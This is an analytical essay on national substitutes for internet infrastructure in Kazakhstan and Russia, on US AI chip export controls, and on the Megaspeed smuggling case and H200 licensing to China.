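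In 2015 the telephone company Kazakhtelecom announced a "national security certificate" that would take effect on 1 January 2016 (notice cited in *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI*, 2024). The plan stalled, but in July 2019 mobile operators began telling customers in the capital to install a certificate. Those who did not could lose access to the sites the state was intercepting, including Facebook and Google services. Officials said the certificate would protect people from fraud and hacking. They ended the trial in early August and said users could remove the certificate.

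Later that month, Google, Mozilla and Apple programmed their browsers to reject the certificate even on devices whose owners had installed it. Browser makers normally respect certificates that people add by hand, because employers use them to inspect traffic on office networks. They made an exception here on the grounds that users had not freely chosen to install the certificate. Kazakhstan tried again with a new certificate in December 2020, and the three companies, joined by Microsoft, blocked that one too.

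After the block, the government could still redirect traffic but could no longer read it quietly. Anyone on an intercepted connection would have seen an error in place of Facebook, whether or not they had installed the certificate. The government would have had to openly cut people off from popular sites or give up, and it gave up both times. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) argues that governments should obtain certificates from independent authorities instead of running their own. That is good advice as long as independent authorities will serve them, but in 2022 many stopped serving Russia.

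### Russia's law of 2019

Russia's sovereign internet law took effect in November 2019. Its sponsors presented it as a defence against the United States, whose 2018 cyber strategy they called aggressive. The law requires internet providers to install state-supplied equipment that can inspect and filter traffic. In an emergency, it lets the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, take central control of traffic routing. It also created a national domain name system, which providers have had to use since 2021.

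The national DNS is a set of state-run servers with their own copy of the information that a resolver needs. If ICANN removed .ru from the root, Russian providers could keep finding .ru websites through these servers. The system normally returns mostly the same answers as the global DNS, because Russians still want to reach foreign websites and foreigners still want to reach Russian ones. The state can also use it to withhold answers, as Italy does against pirates. Users in both countries can get around this by switching to another resolver, but the filtering equipment inside Russian providers' networks is harder to avoid.

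The Russian law is an example of what Komaitis (2026) calls "anticipatory sovereignty" in *Internet Protocols, Power and the Rebirth of the Border*. He argues that states build substitutes because they cannot rule out that the United States will one day use its control over internet infrastructure, whether or not it has done so. This fits the DNS well, because no government had ever removed a country from the root for political reasons. It is less convincing as a full account of the law, because filtering equipment inside every provider's network greatly helps the state control what Russians read but does little to protect Russia from an American cut-off.

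Russia's preparations also did not match what happened. Ukraine asked ICANN to remove .ru in 2022, but ICANN refused, so Russia did not need its national DNS for that purpose. Certificates were the real problem. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) describes how sanctions led foreign certificate authorities to revoke Russian organisations' certificates in large numbers, and how Russia responded by creating its own authority. The digital ministry opened it in March 2022 and offered certificates free of charge.

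### What the substitutes cost and what they gave

The ministry could create a certificate authority quickly but could not make Chrome or Safari trust it. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, added the authority to its own browser. In other browsers, users saw a warning unless they installed the state's certificate by hand. Sberbank, the country's largest bank, began moving its websites to state certificates later that year, so its customers had to switch browsers or install the certificate.

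Installing the certificate by hand carries the same danger that browser makers saw in Kazakhstan. Anyone who installs it to reach their bank also gives the Russian state the ability to impersonate other websites to them. That doesn't prove the state has used this ability, and Russia had a better reason than Kazakhstan to issue certificates, because Russian websites had lost theirs. But users who need the certificate can avoid the risk only by keeping a separate browser for the sites that require it.

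In return, the state gained protection from one kind of sanction. Foreign certificate authorities cannot revoke a certificate that the ministry signed, so banks and public services can keep encrypted websites running for Russians who accept the state's certificate authority. This protection is mostly limited to Russia. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* points out that national authorities still depend on browser makers to accept them, and a foreign customer has little reason to install a Russian certificate. Russian companies that sell abroad therefore still need a foreign authority.

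Russia has not left the global DNS either. The digital ministry's draft rules for suspending .ru names would work worldwide only because resolvers everywhere follow ICANN's root to the Russian registry. If Russia cut itself off, it could still make a critic's .ru site unreachable at home, but foreign resolvers could keep using an old copy of the records. The government therefore has a reason to use the shared DNS and keep the national one in reserve.

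### Leakage weakens control and fragmentation shrinks it

An Italian who switches DNS resolvers still uses the same domain names, networks and streaming sites, so this evasion is leakage. AGCOM can pursue the new resolver, as it did with Cloudflare, and regain some control. Each attempt involves more companies, including foreign ones with little reason to obey, and increases the harm from a mistaken report. The blocking still applies to everyone in Italy, but it stops fewer people than the law was meant to stop.

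When a Russian bank uses a state certificate, Google can no longer disable the bank's website for its customers by removing an authority from Chrome, because they reach the site through Yandex's browser or a certificate they installed themselves. Stricter rules in Chrome would only give them another reason to leave. Google still has as much power as before over everyone who stayed. This fragmentation can be partial, since the same people may use Chrome and ordinary certificates for the rest of the web.

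Kazakhstan's failure shows that a national substitute may have to replace more than one part of a system. Its certificate bypassed the browser makers' lists of trusted certificates but still had to work inside their browsers, so they could block it with an update. Russia had a popular browser of its own, and its certificates survived. With AI chips, a Chinese company moves from leakage to fragmentation when it replaces smuggled Nvidia chips with Chinese ones.

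## AI chip export controls and the Megaspeed case

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but some Chinese companies have obtained them through intermediaries. The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore company that acquired Nvidia hardware worth billions of dollars. Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its best chips into China. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abandoned that position before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

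### Why the supply chain is hard to bypass

A company that can't buy Nvidia's chips could try to make its own, but it would face a dominant supplier at every stage. The table lists market share figures from the OECD, mostly for 2024 and 2025, alongside the main alternatives.

| Stage | Leading company | Share | Main alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All | None |
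| Contract manufacture of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent | Samsung, Intel |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix (South Korea) | Over half | Samsung, Micron |
| Graphics processors for AI | Nvidia (United States) | Over 80 per cent | AMD |

ASML's newest machines fire a laser at droplets of molten tin to produce light with a wavelength short enough to print very fine circuits. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. Chinese factories instead use ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines. These machines can print fine circuits by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra pass takes time and can misalign the patterns, so the factory gets fewer working chips.

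The machines alone aren't enough. Samsung and Intel buy them too, but TSMC still makes most advanced chips because it gets more working chips from each silicon wafer. Memory is a separate obstacle. Manufacturers stack memory chips and mount them beside the processor so that it spends less time idle, waiting for data.

Chip design, Nvidia's stage, is the easiest to replace. Google designs AI chips for itself, and AMD sells a rival product. Many customers stay with Nvidia because programmers have written AI software for its CUDA platform since 2007, and moving to another chip means adapting and retesting that software. A large Chinese company could pay for this work, but it would still need a manufacturer for its chips, and US rules bar TSMC from making the most powerful AI chips for Chinese customers.

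The remaining way to get restricted chips is to order them under another name. Chris McGuire, who favours stricter controls, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that the US government had not fully enforced its restrictions on Chinese shell companies having AI chips made at TSMC and Samsung, and that it reimposed them in November 2026. He also expects Congress to pass the MATCH Act, which would ban the export of ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines to China. These are the more capable of the older types of chipmaking machine.

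### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips mainly in Taiwan, where US export law would ordinarily have no force. The foreign direct product rule extends that law to goods made abroad with American technology. In outline, it covers a foreign-made AI chip if both of these are true:

1. The chip is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or comes from a factory whose essential equipment is.
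2. The chip is powerful enough to be on the US control list, and is going to a country or buyer that the rule names.

Nearly every advanced factory meets the first condition because it uses machines from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. A manufacturer that ignored the rule would risk losing those machines and the parts and repairs they need.

For the second condition, the rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is

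312 × 16 = 4,992

This is just above the original threshold of 4,800. The later H100 scores about 15,800. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, scores 2,368, well under the threshold.

A seller must determine the chip's TPP, the country it is going to, and where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered. If the rules require a licence, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department. After delivery, the bureau's agents can visit the buyer to check that the chips are there, but they generally need the host government's cooperation. Until such a visit, enforcement depends on what the buyer discloses and how thoroughly the seller checks.

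The government has changed the rules repeatedly, often to close a gap that a company had found:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | China needs a licence for chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more |
| October 2023 | The data-exchange test goes, because Nvidia had sold China an A100 with a slower connection. Companies with headquarters in China now need a licence wherever they operate |
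| December 2024 | Controls extend to high-bandwidth memory |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces limits on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration drops the plan in May, before companies have to comply |
| April 2025 | The H20 needs a licence too. The government agrees to grant licences that summer |
| December 2025 | President Trump announces that Nvidia may sell its more powerful H200 to China |

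The 2023 change made the licence requirement for Nvidia's best chips depend on the buyer's nationality, so a Chinese company in Singapore needed a licence even though a Singaporean company did not.

### Megaspeed's new owner

The Commerce Department announced the headquarters rule on 17 October 2023. About three weeks later, Megaspeed passed from a holding company owned by Alice Huang, an executive, to a newly incorporated Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire takes this sequence from the New York Times. He adds that Megaspeed then had no customers or experience of running data centres, and that it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It still obtained a large commitment from the Chinese technology company Alibaba, borrowed billions of dollars, and bought chips that suppliers shipped without a licence because Megaspeed was Singaporean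 on paper.

The timing is suspicious because the change of ownership put Megaspeed outside a rule that was three weeks old, but the timing does not show who controlled the new owner. When Senator Ruben Gallego asked about the transfer, Jensen Huang replied that he had never heard of the holding company and that Megaspeed was "a Singaporean company with Singaporean ownership". The exchange appears in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony U.S. Senate Committee on Banking*, a transcript published by Decoding Fox News (2026), a newsletter hostile to the administration.

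Huang also testified that he met Alice Huang in late 2023 at a dinner for Nvidia's new cloud customers in Southeast Asia, and that almost all the executives there ran young companies. This is a fair answer to the point about inexperience, because the AI boom created many new cloud companies. But it does little to address the other warning signs. A company with almost no money, a four-day-old corporate owner and a large Chinese customer deserved a closer look than most start-ups.

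A more serious allegation concerns Nvidia's own staff. The Information's *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls* cites three people with direct knowledge who say Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang months before the 2022 controls took effect. This could not have broken rules that did not yet apply, but if the account is right, some people at Nvidia knew early on which customer she might be buying for.

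### Orders worth billions

Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records showing $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware that the United States does not allow China to buy freely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The 110 contracts were approved in 2024 and 2025 (The News International, *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur*, 2026). They included $3.6 billion in deposits from an Alibaba subsidiary and an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 chips from a supplier linked to Inspur, a Chinese server maker (Stanciuc, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*, 2026).

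EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gives a much lower total of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion in hardware since 2023, including more than 136,000 graphics processors. The two totals need not conflict, because the lower one counts equipment that Megaspeed acquired, while contracts can include equipment that never arrived or count the same equipment twice as it passes from supplier to customer. The lower total works out at about $35,000 per processor, a believable price for advanced chips and the servers around them. It is the better estimate of what Megaspeed had, although neither figure comes from an audit.

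Alibaba's deposits don't prove that chips entered China. Alibaba could have used chips in a Malaysian data centre over the internet, and US rules largely allowed Chinese companies to rent computing power this way until November 2026. Buying the chips for a company that was really Chinese, or shipping them to Shanghai, would have required a licence. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) reproduces the opening statement of Senator Tim Scott, the committee's chairman, who grouped smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access together as ways to "evade or outright violate" the controls. The difference matters for Megaspeed because avoiding the controls by lawful means is not a crime.

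### The ban and the chips that kept arriving

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives the official chronology. Commerce noticed suspicious activity and began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. That month, US agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed in person and interviewed Alice Huang, identified in the statement as its chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

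Nvidia has given different explanations for the ban. Jensen Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed's ownership was not the reason. He also said that Nvidia had learned at some point after 2024 that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres. A person familiar with a call to the White House in about August 2026 said that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, had said Nvidia stopped doing business with Megaspeed because of bad publicity about Alice Huang. Teter also described her as "not as important" in the company as she claimed, which is hard to reconcile with the government calling her its chief executive.

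Nvidia chips continued to reach Megaspeed after the ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that found Malaysian trade records of Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, five months after the ban. Nvidia says that the ban is still in force and that Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements. Spare parts are unlikely to explain a shipment of that size.

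McGuire suggests that other Nvidia customers supplied the chips. Nvidia's list binds only Nvidia, which sells most of its chips to companies that build servers and resell them. He names Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, as one possible source. Inspur is on the US Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. But the controls do not prohibit selling AI chips to a Chinese company inside the United States, so Aivres could buy them freely. Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers, and the $804 million order from an Inspur-linked company fits this explanation. No published record traces the November shipment to Aivres.

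Nvidia's attempts to count the chips were unreliable, so the US government could not depend on its assurances. In mid-November 2025 Nvidia told Bloomberg that its inspections had found everything where it should be. The next month it said it had checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips were there. Bloomberg discovered that Nvidia had told US officials it sold 50,000 fewer chips to Megaspeed through partners than it had. Of eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited, two said they had no Megaspeed hardware. These errors could mean that Nvidia was being deceptive, or that it doesn't know where its chips go after the first sale.

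The government was also slow. Nvidia said in November 2025 that it had asked officials whether it needed to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until 23 November 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). That was 17 months after its agents had visited. Investigators sometimes delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed already knew it was under suspicion. An earlier listing would have obliged every supplier to stop, including those that had never seen Nvidia's list.

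The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and officials will deny them licences by default. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, but does not state that diversion occurred.

### What Huang admitted

The Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for about three hours on 3 December. He told Scott that, "regretfully", he did believe smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips inside. He said the "leakages" happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers, according to the first part of the Decoding Fox News transcript. He did not say that Megaspeed was responsible, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

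Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Huang said only that it was his "belief" that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer the company believed was diverting them to China. He also said that the users of companies that rent out computing power are hard to identify because "they're not my customers".

That defence is narrower than it sounds, because US export rules count awareness of a high probability that something is true as knowledge, and allow investigators to infer knowledge from a seller's deliberate avoidance of the facts. Nvidia could therefore have broken the law without believing that Megaspeed was a smuggler, if its staff saw enough warning signs and ignored them. Huang's testimony established that he knew of the government's investigation in 2024, at least five months before the ban. The investigation didn't prove that the suspicion was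 right, but it was a strong reason to check.

The best evidence of what Nvidia knew may be in the government's files. Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*, reports that a Republican senator has demanded the letters in which Commerce may have warned the company. Huang's own answers have been less useful. In nearly twelve hours of questioning by House members on 1 December, he said "I do not recall" 138 times, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026).

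Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, made claims that go beyond the public evidence. She said that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up illegally in data centres and in a project in Shanghai, and that Commerce had reportedly muzzled its own investigators. If officials held back to protect Nvidia's sales, that would be regulatory capture. Commerce credited the investigation to its own "excellent work". Both Warren and the department have an interest in the accounts they give. The committee has authorised a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, if he does not appear on 17 December.

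Much of the press coverage has been about Huang's affair with Alice Huang. US officials say she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. China denies the espionage claims, and Huang testified that he did not believe she was an intelligence asset. The relationship gave him a conflict of interest over a customer under investigation. The case about the chips doesn't depend on it, because the imports, the miscounted stock and the thin finances would need explaining anyway.

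No court has ruled on any of this. A Justice Department official told Newsweek on the day of the hearing that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. That statement counts in their favour, but the investigation of Megaspeed is still open and the official did not say how closely anyone had examined Nvidia.

### Prosecutions and estimates

Prosecutors have had more success against smaller smugglers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Houston company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. The same day, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Warren asked whether he would now silence his own prosecutors (*Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China*). In Singapore, prosecutors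 charged three men in February 2025 with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. The servers, worth about $390 million, had gone on to Malaysia. The charge was fraud because Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls as such.

Company accounts are little help in finding the rest. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18 per cent of its revenue to Singapore, or $23.7 billion out of $130.5 billion. But shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent of revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of goods billed there went somewhere else. Nvidia explained that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is common and lawful for multinational companies. The gap therefore doesn't measure smuggling, but it does show that an invoice is very weak evidence of where a chip is, and that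 a smuggler's order can look much like a lawful customer's.

The best-known estimate of the total comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In June 2025 it estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with 140,000 as its middle figure. The range is wide because the center worked largely from press reports of individual deals and had to estimate how many went unreported. The Financial Times used sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had been sold in China in three months of 2025. Its evidence is better for the deals it covers, but its figure is only a minimum.

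Court cases give a smaller minimum. If the chips in the Houston case cost $35,000 each, there were about 4,600 of them, roughly 3 per cent of the think tank's middle estimate for a single year. Megaspeed's 136,000 processors can't simply be added to any of these totals, because nobody has published how many left the data centres where they were supposed to be, and some may already be in the other estimates.

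### Does leakage make the controls useless?

One reading of this record is that the controls fail at their only purpose, because Chinese companies that want Nvidia's chips can get them, while Nvidia loses lawful sales and China gains a reason to build its own industry. Defenders of the controls reply that nobody expected them to stop every chip. They say the aim is to make computing power more expensive for Chinese developers and to delay their access to it.

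The cost part of the reply is easy to quantify. Suppose a buyer has a fixed budget, pays a premium *m* over the normal price, and loses a share *s* of the chips to seizure or fraud. Compared with an unrestricted buyer, it ends up with this fraction of the chips:

(1 − *s*) / (1 + *m*)

The Financial Times found servers with smuggled chips selling at a premium of about 50 per cent. If a tenth of the chips are also lost, a figure chosen only for illustration, the buyer ends up with 0.9 / 1.5, or 60 per cent, of the chips the same money would otherwise have bought. Smuggled chips also come without Nvidia's support, and often in small batches that are hard to combine into the large, uniform clusters used to train leading models. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money, and the company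 had little to gain by inventing the problem.

So the reply works well against smugglers like those in Houston, but much less well against what investigators suspect of Megaspeed. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner, and still was in November 2026. It could order openly and in bulk, with bank financing, and its suppliers needed no licence. If it was acting for Chinese users, they may have paid little more than an American company would and waited hardly any longer. Its 136,000 processors would fill almost seven clusters of 20,000 chips, the size Sastry and colleagues used as their example of a large AI data centre.

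Even then, the controls would have had some effect. Without them, Alibaba would not have needed a Singaporean intermediary and could have bought as many chips as Nvidia would sell it, for use in its own data centers. The leak should be compared with those unrestricted purchases, which would almost certainly have been larger. In fiscal 2025 alone, when its best chips were already off limits, Nvidia billed customers in China and Hong Kong for $17.1 billion, more than three times what Megaspeed seems to have acquired since 2023.

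The defenders' reply can excuse any leak, because any leak can be described as a delay. To test it, officials would need to know how many chips got through and when. Huang did not give the senators a number. McGuire argues that investigators must now go through the records of Nvidia and all its customers to find out which data centres received the chips. He considers the case a "massive compliance failure" inside Nvidia and a warning against leaving enforcement to private companies. He is right about enforcement, whatever the investigation finds about Nvidia's compliance. A seller that earns tens of thousands of dollars from each chip has little reason to look for reasons to refuse an order, and the rules let Nvidia accept a four-day-old owner at face value.

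The government's November 2026 rule addresses this weakness by requiring a licence for AI chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil. Officials can now examine a buyer in those countries before the chips leave, whatever its nationality on paper. Nvidia has also developed software to report where its chips are, although Huang conceded that some customers and countries may not accept it. A new shell company could still set up in a country the rule doesn't cover, but it would have to find a data centre, electricity and a willing supplier there, which takes time and is harder to hide than a change of owner.

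## Licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China

Restricted chips can reach China through licensed sales as well as smuggling. In 2026, the US government began licensing sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. The H200 has almost seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which the same administration had restricted nine months earlier.

### The H20 and the first payment

The H20's processor is slow enough to stay under the original US limits, but its memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second. Fast memory helps in running a trained model, because the chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters. When the Commerce Department restricted H20 sales to China in April 2025, it cited the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and supplies it could no longer use.

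Officials reversed their policy that July and assured Nvidia that it would get licences soon. Wccftech reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, objected that the H20 had helped Chinese developers such as DeepSeek rise. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from the licensed sales.

The payment was legally questionable because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises the controls, forbids charging a fee to consider a licence application. There was also little revenue to share, because Chinese authorities questioned the H20's security and discouraged companies from buying it.

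In December 2025 President Trump asked for a larger share, 25 per cent, in return for letting Nvidia sell the H200. This time the government chose to collect the money as a tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so the importer pays the tariff when they enter the United States, even though they are only passing through on their way to China.

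### What the January rule requires

Before 2026, officials reviewed applications to sell such chips to China under a "presumption of denial", meaning they refused unless the applicant showed a strong reason to approve. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this on 15 January with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

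The H200 has a total processing performance of about 15,800 and memory bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, is only just within the limits, and Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips exceed them. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not explain the limits, but they are so close to the MI325X's figures that officials probably started from the products they wanted to allow.

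The seller also has to meet these conditions:

| Subject | What the seller must provide |
|---|---|
| Volume | Evidence that exports of the chip to China and Macau are no more than 50 per cent of shipments to US customers |
| US supply | Certification that the exports will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from chips for US customers |
| End use | Confirmation that the chips are not for military or weapons purposes, and a description of the buyer's physical security |
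| Remote users | The buyer's procedures for screening its customers, and a list of intended cloud users from China, Russia and six other places |
| Testing | Confirmation from an independent US laboratory that the chips perform as described |

The volume cap works on totals since the chip's launch. If *U* is the computing power of all the H200s that Nvidia has shipped to US customers, the amount *E* that it may export to China and Macau is

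*E* ≤ 0.5 × *U*

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to US customers, it could send 500,000 to China, or a third of the combined total. The H200 went on sale in 2024, so Nvidia started with an allowance from more than a year of US sales, and the cap did not stop the company from using it all at once. However, the cap does not count Blackwell chips, which US customers can buy but Chinese customers cannot, so the US lead in lawfully sold computing power would be larger than two to one.

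The laboratory may test a sample from each batch. This can catch a chip that is more powerful than its licence allows, but it cannot show who will use it. To learn about the users, the bureau relies mainly on descriptions that the buyer gives the seller and the seller passes on, although the bureau promises to confirm the relevant parts routinely. ICANN's board rejected the sale of .org partly because the buyer's safeguards depended on people the buyer could influence.

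One licence condition bars buyers that rent out computing power from transferring the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the licence does not name, unless the bureau agrees. Read literally, this would stop Alibaba from publishing open weights for a model it had trained on licensed H200s. The condition would be hard to enforce because an outsider can't easily tell which chips a company used to train a model.

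Under the rule, direct shipments from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to send the chips through the United States, where the laboratory can test them and customs can collect the tariff. The presumption also applies to shipments to Chinese companies' data centres in other countries. Alibaba therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Hangzhou than for one in Malaysia, where US agents would generally find it easier to inspect the chips.

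### What officials approved and what arrived

Licensing records are normally confidential, but in November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee used its powers under the Export Control Reform Act to publish some. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the bureau approved more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

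Those four companies received 31 per cent of the approvals, and all four are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this "astonishing". But the department added some of them only after they had received their licences, and being listed does not by itself bar a company from receiving American goods. The January rule excludes "military end users", which the Commerce Department defines separately. Tencent's licences are the hardest to defend, because the Defense Department had listed the company a year before the rule.

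The approval of New Matrix is more troubling. According to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), which relays a New York Times investigation, the department cleared this Beijing company to assemble H200 servers even though its office was empty. Chinese records linked its owners to Wise Road Capital, an investment fund the department had blacklisted in 2024. Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House committee, called New Matrix and Maginfra, another company in Nvidia's applications, "fake companies" and suspected smuggling fronts. Neither company answered reporters' questions, and nobody has shown that either diverted a chip. Still, a visit to the office or a search of corporate records should have led officials to ask more questions before approving the sale.

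Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, which gave officials little help in telling buyers apart. Nvidia replied that the review took more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The bureau said several agencies take part in such decisions. Stacy Rasgon, a financial analyst, thought approving about one chip in four did not look careless. That ratio is weak evidence of careful review, because sellers choose how many chips to request, and officials could reject most requests and still do poor checks on the buyers they approve.

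In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong despite the approvals (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them, without explaining why.

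Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong that month, waiting for Beijing to let them into the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion in revenue would cover only about 70,000 to 100,000 chips at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Buyers may not have paid for most of the stored chips yet, or the estimate may be far too high. The revenue figure is the safer guide to how many chips Nvidia had sold.

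### Is this capture?

The H200 decision counts as capture only if officials knowingly used their licensing power to serve Nvidia or a purpose outside their mandate.

Nvidia had access to the administration. Huang lobbied for months before the January rule, and *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes Huang and Trump as having brokered the H200 arrangement. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that in September 2026 the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften new chip restrictions in the annual defence bill.

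The White House also played a part in Huang's return to Nvidia. He resigned in November 2026 over the affair with Megaspeed's Alice Huang and other allegations, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. The board cited the US government's input in concluding that his return posed no national security risk, and Trump claimed credit, according to NPR. This shows an unusually close relationship, but it is weak evidence about the licences because it came ten months after the rule and the government influenced the company rather than the reverse. The Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed on the same day, and a week earlier it had made Nvidia's sales in South-East Asia harder. Those steps are also poor evidence of what officials wanted in January, because they followed a public scandal.

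The best defence of the decision is that an elected president changed a policy he had the power to change. Trump announced the change publicly, and the bureau published a rule with conditions. A president could accept in good faith Huang's argument that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". Companies often persuade governments, and a decision isn't captured just because a company lobbied for it and profits from it. Trump also withheld Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the company would most have liked to sell.

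The 25 per cent payment is harder to defend. Congress authorised export controls for national security and foreign policy, not to raise revenue. Paying the US Treasury doesn't change whether a chip is safe to sell to a Chinese company, so there is no security reason to demand the payment. But the money probably wasn't the motive for the decision. A quarter of $2.4 billion is $600 million, a trivial sum for a government that spends about $7 trillion a year. Trump more likely wanted the payment to make the sale look like a good deal for Americans.

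By the strict definition, the public evidence does not show that Nvidia captured the bureau. The H200 decision was a policy change, and it could be a mistake without being capture. The payment was a use of the licensing power outside its mandate, so that part of the arrangement does meet the definition. New Matrix would be a case of capture if officials knew about the empty office and approved the sale to please Nvidia, but a case of carelessness if they missed it because of Kessler's haste.

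### Beijing's own restrictions

Chinese officials have limited H200 purchases even though American officials were willing to approve them. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported in August that Beijing had allowed in a limited number, and that most of the chips each company was licensed to buy had to stay outside the mainland. ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reported that the rest were to stay in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each.

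Beijing wants to reduce China's dependence on American technology, and the US record gives it good reason. Washington allowed sales of the H20, restricted them, and allowed them again within two years. Chinese buyers have already been cut off several times, unlike Russia, which prepared its national DNS for a cut-off that never came. A Chinese company that built its data centres around the H200 would have to worry that this president or the next might stop the supply.

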